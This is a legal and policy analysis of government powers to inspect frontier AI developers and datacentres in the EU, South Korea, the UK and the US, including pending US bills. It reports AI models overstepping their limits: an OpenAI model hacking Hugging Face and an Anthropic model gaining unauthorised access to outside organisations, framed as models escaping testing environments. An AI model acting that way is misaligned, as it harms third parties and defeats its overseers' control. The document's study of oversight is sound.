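CCIA Europe's strongest legal objection is to interim measures. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act provides for interim measures against AI systems but not against models. The Commission cites as its authority Article 92(6), which covers arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers procedure in cases that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict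 a model's availability, and that an interim order only lets it do so sooner. A court would probably have to decide this the first time a company challenged such an order.

CCIA Europe's objection to appointing experts straight from the scientific panel is weaker, because Article 92 expressly allows this. Under the heading "rights of defence", it also complains that access to the file is too broad, since a company under investigation could see source code and trade secrets belonging to others. The association has to speak both for companies accused of a breach, which would usually want to see more of the file, and for companies whose documents are in it, which would want others to see less.

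### Entering a company's premises

Article 75a lets officials enter a building in cases involving AI systems, which are the products and services that people use, such as chatbots. None of the powers over models allows this.

The EU added the article through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Officials have probably been able to use the article since 2 August at the latest, when the AI Office's main enforcement powers began.

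Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials inspecting a company may enter its business premises, land or property in the European Union. They may examine and copy books, data and other material in any medium, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may also seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. If anyone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary, and the AI Office must apply for a judge's permission where national law requires it.

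The AI Office appears to be able to inspect a company without warning. It must tell the national authority before an inspection, but it need not tell the company the purpose until the inspection takes place. It must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before then. It can also order a company to keep documents, which reduces the risk that they will be gone before an inspection.

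The article covers only two kinds of AI system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026): those based on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT and Claude are in the first group because OpenAI and Anthropic develop both the model and the product, but a start-up's legal assistant built on another company's model is not. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists exceptions that remain under national authorities, including systems for courts, police, border control and financial institutions.

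The inspection powers in Article 75a therefore probably do not cover a company that only develops a model and sells access to other businesses. The article grants those powers for supervising AI systems, and the Act deals with model developers in a separate section that contains no right of entry. Lawmakers could have added one in July 2026 but did not, which suggests they did not want it there. The argument for coverage is that officials may enter the premises of an "operator", a term that includes providers, and the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops a general-purpose model.

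This gap is smaller in practice because the best-known developers all sell products built on their own models. The AI Office could enter OpenAI's premises in the Union over a suspected breach involving ChatGPT. Officials might see records there about the underlying model, and Article 75a lets them use what they collect for the purpose of the whole AI Act, not only its rules on systems. But they have to state the subject of the inspection and look for material relevant to it. A company would object if officials inspecting a chatbot's labelling took the training logs of an unreleased model.

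The limit to premises in the Union is more serious. If a developer trains its models in Texas, the AI Office can demand documents about the run and access to the finished model, but it can't send anyone to count the chips. Article 75a allows remote inspections, and the geographical limit applies only to physical entry, so officials in Brussels could perhaps examine records held on an American server. But they would see only what the company chose to show them, which is little better than sending an information request. The limit also gives developers that want to avoid inspectors a reason to keep their training clusters out of Europe.

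Article 75a is not designed for checking compute, even inside the Union. The Act's list of operators includes manufacturers, importers and distributors but not companies that only rent out computing power, so it is doubtful whether officials could enter a compute provider's halls to look at a customer's racks. The article also does not expressly allow them to install a power meter or remove a chip for testing.

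### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that supervision before August had been very cooperative, and that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

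Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports, from an interview with EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety, but Virkkunen did not say how many or name them. She asked how these developers protected their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored use after release. Nobody has reported a question about training compute.

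The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 has no separate category of simple request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Euractiv nevertheless reports that if a company ignored a first request, the Commission could send another, and the company would face a fine for not responding to that one. A company could probably use this to delay by some weeks.

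### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The next requests concerned the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry on 14 October. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the European Commission had convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

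Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents. gdpr.blog.hu (2024) sets out the relevant passages. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes models "used before their placing on the market" solely for research, development and prototyping. Both incidents happened during testing, so on this reading the Commission has no case.

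On the opposing view, the breach was a failure to assess risk rather than the test itself. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as such a failure, even if they occurred during internal research. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission includes loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that the Act covers. According to recital 97, the duties apply once the model goes on the market.

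Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which models were involved and when the companies released them. The exemption looks weak for a model that was already on sale in Europe, because it is hard to see how a test of it could be "before" its placing on the market. It looks strong for a model the company never released. A model that escaped in June and went on sale in September falls in between. The Commission could hardly punish the escape itself, but it could ask whether the company took the escape into account in the risk assessment for the release.

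Timing is another difficulty because the duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, and the companies' lawyers could argue that the Commission may not fine anyone for conduct before 2 August.

If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the AI Office can do little about a dangerous training run while it is under way, and perhaps nothing about a model that a company keeps for its own research. Article 52 of the Act is some evidence against that reading, because it requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold, which may be well before release.

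On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Forty people

The AI Office has far fewer staff than this work requires. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If all 40 only guarded datacentres, they could fill eight round-the-clock posts. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, so the Commission can't simply hire outsiders to make up the difference.

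The Digital Omnibus has since added to the AI Office's workload by making it responsible for AI systems as well as models. The Office can charge a company for the cost of investigating non-compliant systems, which may help with funding but not with hiring people who can read a training log.

Christoph compares the AI Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and included people with years of experience in competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months and against other platforms soon afterwards, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, so the AI Office may well be no faster.

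### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If the science ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, Article 40 lets it demand material from an AI company or send officials into the company's offices and workplaces to examine records and other items. The ministry can investigate breaches of duties including those on safety for AI systems above a training compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 FLOP. Korean officials can therefore enter a building to check compliance with a rule based on training compute, which the EU's AI Office probably can't do under the EU's rules on models.

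Korea's maximum fine is tiny by comparison, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least the first year. Large foreign companies have to appoint a representative in Korea, but their training clusters are usually abroad, so the ministry, like the AI Office, is far from the sites it would need to inspect.

The UK has no general law on AI models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement. The UK's strongest inspection powers come from cybersecurity law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, extends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 to datacentres of at least 1 megawatt, enough to power roughly 1,000 H100s. The threshold is 10 megawatts for datacentres that a company runs only for its own use. Under the 2018 regulations, inspectors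 can enter premises at any reasonable time, copy or remove documents, examine equipment and carry out tests.

On paper, that power is closer to what a chip inspector needs than anything in the AI Act, and it applies to the operator of the building whether or not that company develops AI. But the inspections are meant to check whether a datacentre can withstand attacks and failures. An undeclared training run would not breach the security rules, even if an inspector noticed it. The datacentre duties also start only when ministers make further regulations.

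## What can US agencies compel today?

No US statute gives officials a general right to inspect AI developers or datacentres. To check how a company uses its compute, a federal agency must use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as defence production, consumer protection or export control. Some states have frontier AI laws, but these laws rely mainly on disclosure.

Suppose the site from the earlier example is in Texas. It has 50,000 chips, which the company says it uses only for inference. Officials could obtain quite different things depending on which of the available powers they used.

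| Power | When officials can use it | What it could get them at the Texas site |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | For purposes under the Act, which concerns national defence | Logs, sworn testimony and possibly entry |
| Federal Trade Commission demands | To investigate unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, written answers and testimony |
| Export enforcement | When controlled chips may have gone to the wrong party | Purchase and shipping records, perhaps a count of the chips |
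| Validated end-user reviews | When a datacentre abroad has agreed to them | Nothing |
| California and New York laws | When a developer meets the compute and revenue tests | Safety documents and incident reports, and more by subpoena |

### The Defense Production Act

The closest thing to an inspection power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Under that section, set out in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. That includes compute providers and chip sellers, whom the EU's AI Office can't question under its powers over models.

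The president can use section 705 only to administer or enforce the Act, although the text lets him judge what is necessary. Since 2003 the permitted uses have expressly included studies of whether US industry can support national defence. Before an inquiry starts, a competent authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal agency or "other responsible agency" already has adequate data. A developer might argue that California already holds its safety reports, but this would probably fail because those reports don't contain training logs.

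Section 705 is weaker on enforcement. If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to testify or produce documents, and can punish further refusal as contempt. The enforcement clause doesn't mention entry to premises, so to enforce an inspection the government would probably have to rely on the next section of the Act, which lets a court order compliance with any of the Act's provisions. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would also apply.

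A wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General sentencing law probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. The threat of prison for an executive is likely to matter more.

A company can supply a copy of its records, certified under oath as accurate, instead of sending the originals to Washington. This would be a reasonable way to collect training logs, and anyone who signed a false copy could be prosecuted. But the oath would cover only the accuracy of the copy, not whether the original logs were complete. The government must generally keep information confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

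Another part of the U.S. Code limits the Act to the United States and its territories, so officials could use it at the Texas site but not at a US company's datacentre in Norway.

### How the government used it for AI

President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information on powerful AI models, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had compelled leading developers to report, including on their safety tests.

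Commerce then proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify the government every quarter if they were training a model or acquiring a computing cluster above set thresholds. Covered companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that too, according to AGORA's summary of the proposed rule (2024). A company hiding a training run would therefore have had to lie to the government rather than stay silent, and lying to the government is a crime whether or not the run itself was legal.

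The reports would also have stated who owned and possessed a model's weights, how the company protected them and how the model performed in structured tests, according to Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024).

The reporting thresholds were 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The Texas site's 50,000 H100s have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, half the cluster threshold, and about 10^20 with 8-bit numbers. So a cluster that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in two months might not have met the cluster threshold. The training threshold would still have applied to the run, but the government would have had no declaration of the hardware to compare with the developer's account.

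President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect AI reports but left section 705 unchanged, so a president could order new reports without asking Congress.

It is less certain that a court would uphold them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the 2024 proposal as an amendment to its regulations on industrial surveys. BIS still carries out such surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America listed a new one covering about 500 manufacturers and the barriers to wider use of 3D printing in the defence industry. A survey of who owns AI chips would be much like this one. A permanent duty to hand over safety results is harder to describe as a study of industrial capacity, although the government could argue that the armed forces need to know whether the models they may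 use are reliable. Surprise visits to enforce a compute cap would be even harder to justify, because the Act contains no such cap.

Courts may soon rule on how far the Act's powers extend. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority* (2026) describes a March 2026 order directing one company, Sable Offshore, to restart an oil pipeline over California's objections. One lawyer it quotes expects courts to be reluctant to let the federal government exceed its traditional powers, particularly since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Another notes that judges defer more to presidents in wartime. The order relies on the Act's power to direct production, so a ruling wouldn't settle what section 705 means, but it could show how loosely judges will let a president define national defence.

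### An authority that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act, including section 705, is temporary. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, but Congress has since extended it three times. The second extension ran from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The latest stopgap spending law, which took effect in early September according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, extended the Act to 11 December 2026.

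The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire within days. A House bill that would extend it to 2031 passed committee 41–0 but had no Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Section 705 might outlast the rest of the Act, because it gives the president powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause lists the few sections that survive, and section 705 isn't among them. The government could reply that the two-year phrase would then mean nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that make words useless. Even if the government won that argument, it could probably use section 705 only to wind up matters under the old Act. A company would have good grounds to challenge a new AI reporting programme started after expiry. A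 company that had already defied a valid demand would still be liable, because the Act preserves liability for earlier breaches.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and is the only federal agency known to be using compulsory powers against frontier developers over safety. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the agency's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and seek documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's follow-up, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but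 didn't name the companies.

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that agencies can use without going to court first. The commissioners pass a resolution authorising the investigation, and one of them signs each demand. A demand can require documents, written answers, testimony and physical objects, so in principle the FTC could ask for a chip, but it can't send anyone to inspect a datacentre. A company that objects can ask the commissioners to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment only if it disobeys the court.

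The investigation must concern a practice that could be unfair or deceptive. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The 2026 incidents fit these definitions reasonably well. A company that advertised its agents as safely contained may have misled customers if the agents were breaking into outside systems, and people with data in those systems could hardly have protected themselves. The definitions are a poor fit for a breach of a compute limit. If the company in Texas secretly trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, its chatbot users have lost nothing and probably never read a statement about training compute. The FTC could perhaps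 argue that a hidden run was likely to injure consumers because the resulting model would be dangerous, but it would have to prove the danger as well as the run.

The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had made a public promise. Suppose the developer published a safety framework saying that it would test every model before training passed a certain amount of compute, and advertised this to customers. If it skipped the test, the FTC could investigate the false promise and demand the logs that proved it. Laws that make developers publish their safety practices therefore give the FTC more public commitments to enforce. The FTC would still need to show that the promise mattered to customers, and a developer could reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

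The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, even if it proves the violation. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. This process is slow compared with a 60-day training run. But the FTC has often settled data-security cases on terms that require independent assessments for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could give an outside assessor regular access to its records, which would be much closer to inspection than anything the FTC can demand at the start of a case. Curi reports that Anthropic has told investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

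The FTC also chooses whom to investigate. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi treats the demands for testimony as apparent confirmation. The demands are weak evidence of this, since OpenAI got a document demand of the same length and the FTC says it plans to send more. But a law with a fixed threshold and scheduled inspections would give companies less reason to suspect that they had been singled out.

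### Export enforcement inside the country

Commerce Department agents have stronger powers when they suspect an export offence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, they can inspect books and records, subpoena witnesses, and search for, detain or seize controlled goods. Exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them on request. The Act also authorises end-use checks on buyers abroad.

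These powers suit an investigation into missing chips. If somebody reported that 8,000 of the Texas site's H100s had gone to a buyer in China without a licence, agents could demand the purchase, shipping and resale records from everyone involved, and could probably get a warrant to count the remaining chips. The penalties are also more serious. A wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the civil fine can be twice the value of the transaction. For 8,000 chips at $30,000 each, that fine would be $480 million, or 480 times California's maximum for a violation of SB 53.

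But if all 50,000 chips are still in their racks and an American company is secretly training a model on them, the company has exported nothing. It doesn't need an export licence to buy chips from an American seller or to use them. Agents who came to count chips would have no obvious reason to ask for the training logs. Export rules might apply if the company later sent the model's weights abroad, but by then the training run would be over.

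### Computing power rented from abroad

Export controls have traditionally applied to moving a chip, not renting time on it. A Chinese developer could therefore use Nvidia chips in another country's datacentre without importing any. Commerce began to close this gap in May 2025 with a policy statement on when controls may apply to chips used to train AI models (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The statement updated earlier advice on which activities might need a licence, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

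A new rule goes further by requiring companies to have licences for advanced AI chips used in datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It has applied since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Enforcers now have a reason to ask who a compute provider's customers are and how much computing power each one uses. Billing and usage records contain this information, and Heim and colleagues consider them good enough to identify large training runs. The rule may therefore push providers to keep these records in better order.

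The rule depends on the customer's nationality, which is easier to disguise than a building. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere or divide its work among several providers so that none would see a significant share. Investigators would need records of customers' ownership as well as their chip-hours. The rule also doesn't limit an American developer's training runs or require providers to report when one passes 10^26 FLOP.

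### Access as the price of a licence

An agency can also get access by making inspection a condition of a licence that the government is free to refuse. Officials then enter with the company's consent. A company that turns them away loses the licence, which may hurt it more than a fine, and the government doesn't have to prove a breach first.

Ordinarily, a seller needs a licence for each controlled export. Under the validated end-user programme, the government examines a foreign buyer once and then lets approved goods go to it without separate licences. In return, the buyer accepts limits on use, keeps records and lets US officials review its compliance on site. Commerce opened a version for datacentres in October 2024 and also asked applicants about their customers and security. Avoiding repeated applications is very useful to an operator that expects to buy tens of thousands of chips in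 several batches.

The status of the datacentre version is unclear. According to Akin Gump, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule split that version into "universal" and "national" authorisations in January 2025. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis concluded that the earlier rules therefore remained in effect, which would include the 2024 datacentre programme. But the formal rescission stalled. Commerce sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

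Accounts of the withdrawn rule differ. Chemical Facility Security News, citing a 2025 government agenda, describes a partial rescission and a simpler framework for exports. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide. The plan may have changed between the agenda and the draft. Either way, the withdrawal left the 2025 rule formally in place, although its end had been announced. The 2024 programme is probably still lawful, but an operator could not be sure what terms were on offer or whether they would last.

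Relying on consent also has limits that clearer rules wouldn't fix. A company that already has enough chips can decline to take part, and one that plans to cheat has good reason to. Officials may review only what the agreement covers, which is likely to be the location, security and users of the exported chips. They could check whether a banned customer had used the chips, but would have no right to see the safety tests for a model that a permitted customer had trained on them. The programme is also only for sites abroad, so the company in Texas can't be asked to join.

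The government could offer a similar bargain at home, since it also controls federal contracts, public land and some permits that datacentres need. For example, an agency might require sealed power meters as a condition of building on federal land. It would need legal authority to do so, and developers that built on private land and sold nothing to the government could avoid such conditions.

### California and New York

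State laws apply to American developers training models in the United States. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries give the state some information about models that have not been released to customers. The EU may be unable to get this information if its research exemption covers those models.

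SB 53 gives no official the right to routinely enter a datacentre, test a model or collect training logs. It doesn't require developers to report how much compute a run used, even though that figure determines whether the law applies. A developer that decides it is below 10^26 FLOP and so files nothing doesn't have to show anyone its calculation.

The attorney general can do more once suspicion arises. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general law on state investigations lets the attorney general subpoena records and witnesses. Logs from the Texas site could be relevant if the company had claimed to test every model and an employee said otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a California court could probably order them to hand over records stored in Texas, but it couldn't send a state investigator into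 the building there.

That leaves the state heavily dependent on employees. SB 53 protects certain staff from retaliation if they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Unlike the federal securities programme, the law doesn't pay them a share of the penalty. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 for each one, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career.

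New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers will have to file ownership information with the office. The office can make rules and will publish annual reports.

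The department's bank examiners routinely visit the firms they supervise and inspect their books, but the RAISE Act doesn't extend that power to AI developers. The new office might use its rules to ask developers for better information, perhaps including how much compute they use for training. If a developer refused or lied, the attorney general would have to take it to court, using the state's ordinary subpoena powers to gather evidence.

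## What new US powers are proposed, and who would hold them?

Several bills in Congress would let outsiders see how a frontier developer works, but their sponsors disagree about who should have that access. The four with the most specific access clauses, none of which has become law, are the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) and the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

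| Bill | Trigger | Access | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | A model above 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Licensed private verifiers get "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061 | A model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | The National Security Agency (NSA) gets the model at least 21 days before release, including weights and software "necessary to operate" it | At least $100,000 a day |
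| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | A model above 10^26 FLOP | The Energy Secretary gets code, training data, weights and "detailed information regarding the training", on request | At least $1 million a day |
| Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 | A datacentre used for AI "at scale", or one above 20 megawatts built for power-hungry or liquid-cooled servers | The Energy Secretary may use subpoenas, written questions and inspections | None specified |

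### Private verifiers with a government licence

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations", and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

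At the Texas site, a verifier could ask for training logs and interview engineers, as long as this was reasonably necessary for assessing risk. The developer would have to allow this even for models it uses only internally, which the EU may be unable to reach. But the duty binds only the developer, so if another company owned the building, that company wouldn't have to let the verifier in or hand over its billing records. The verifier would also have no specific duty to check how much compute a run used. Developers would file an annual statement listing their owners and offices, but not their chips or datacentres.

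Under the FRONTIER Act, government officials would learn about a company mostly through the verifier. The Under Secretary could demand the verifier's full report and supporting materials, and could order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill gives officials no power to issue subpoenas or enter buildings. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, and interprets loss of control to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, the hack of Hugging Face that fell below California's reporting threshold would have been reportable if the model was large enough.

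The bill's compute threshold is a serious weakness. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover models below it. By Kaplan's figures, those include most of the 2026 Claude releases. The threshold does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, which closes one loophole.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or a model evading control, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it, and could skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The company has ten days to request a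 hearing, where the department must show adequate evidence. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

Courts could review only the final order, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. The judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring ten years in prison.

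In return, developers would be protected from improvised orders. The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to halt a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not fall back on the Defense Production Act. The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. It is unclear whether obligations under laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, would count as "new".

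Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would let Commerce block a model only with a federal court's approval, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators registered with Commerce would test the models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. AI safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and one said it could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the risk thresholds and change the language overriding state laws.

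### Security and energy agencies

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would apply to models based on their abilities instead of the compute used to train them, so it would cover a strong model trained with little compute. A board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including experts affiliated with AI companies, would develop tests for dangerous performance. Developers would have to give qualifying models to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The Act would also cover models that someone "could" modify to perform dangerously, so developers would have trouble telling whether it applied to them until the board published its tests.

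Under Warner's bill, the NSA could not block a release or make a company fix anything, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes. The law firm contrasts the bill with Executive Order 14409, under which companies may volunteer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The bill would make access compulsory, but the government's role would still be advisory.

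This would do little to help check compute, since weights don't show how many tokens the developer trained the model on. A company that kept its model for internal use would probably never have to hand it over.

The fine is also oddly drafted, because its size could depend partly on how quickly the NSA writes its security guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide it to the NSA. After that, the fine accrues for each day that the model is available without the guidance.

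Senator Josh Hawley's AI Risk Evaluation Act would give officials more of the information they need to count operations. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and supply "detailed information regarding the training", which probably includes logs and chip-hours. The bill would forbid a company to release a model unless it had complied. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, these duties apply only to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. As with other laws whose investigative powers start at a threshold, officials may therefore need the information to establish that they are entitled to demand it.

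Hawley's bill would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage". The bill therefore calls for studying chip monitoring first. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, probably this one.

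Only the Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would expressly let officials inspect datacentres. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI datacentres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Its verification clause would let the Energy Secretary "obtain and verify information" by issuing subpoenas, requiring companies to answer written questions, "conducting inspections" and making future permits conditional on compliance.

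The clause contains almost no procedure. It doesn't specify whether inspectors need a warrant, how much notice they must give, which rooms and records they may see, or how they must protect trade secrets. It sets no penalty for turning inspectors away and no procedure for contesting a subpoena or asking a court to enforce one. Apart from the threat of a lawsuit, the Secretary's main leverage would be withholding future permits. A company with no plans to build could ignore the threat of losing permits, and local authorities issue many of the permits that datacentres need.

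The inspections would also be poorly suited to compute rules, because the inspectors' authority covers the construction ban and quarterly reports on matters such as water, electricity, noise and wages. An inspector checking for an illegal upgrade would have reason to count the racks and compare the total with an earlier visit, but no obvious reason to ask what the chips were training.

### Civilian regulators, a ban and a kill switch

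The FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies under a measure that Gold (2026) describes in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. If the law required a developer to disclose its training compute, a false figure would itself be a violation, and the FTC would no longer have to show that the figure mattered to customers.

Senate negotiators also discussed a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The draft also included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

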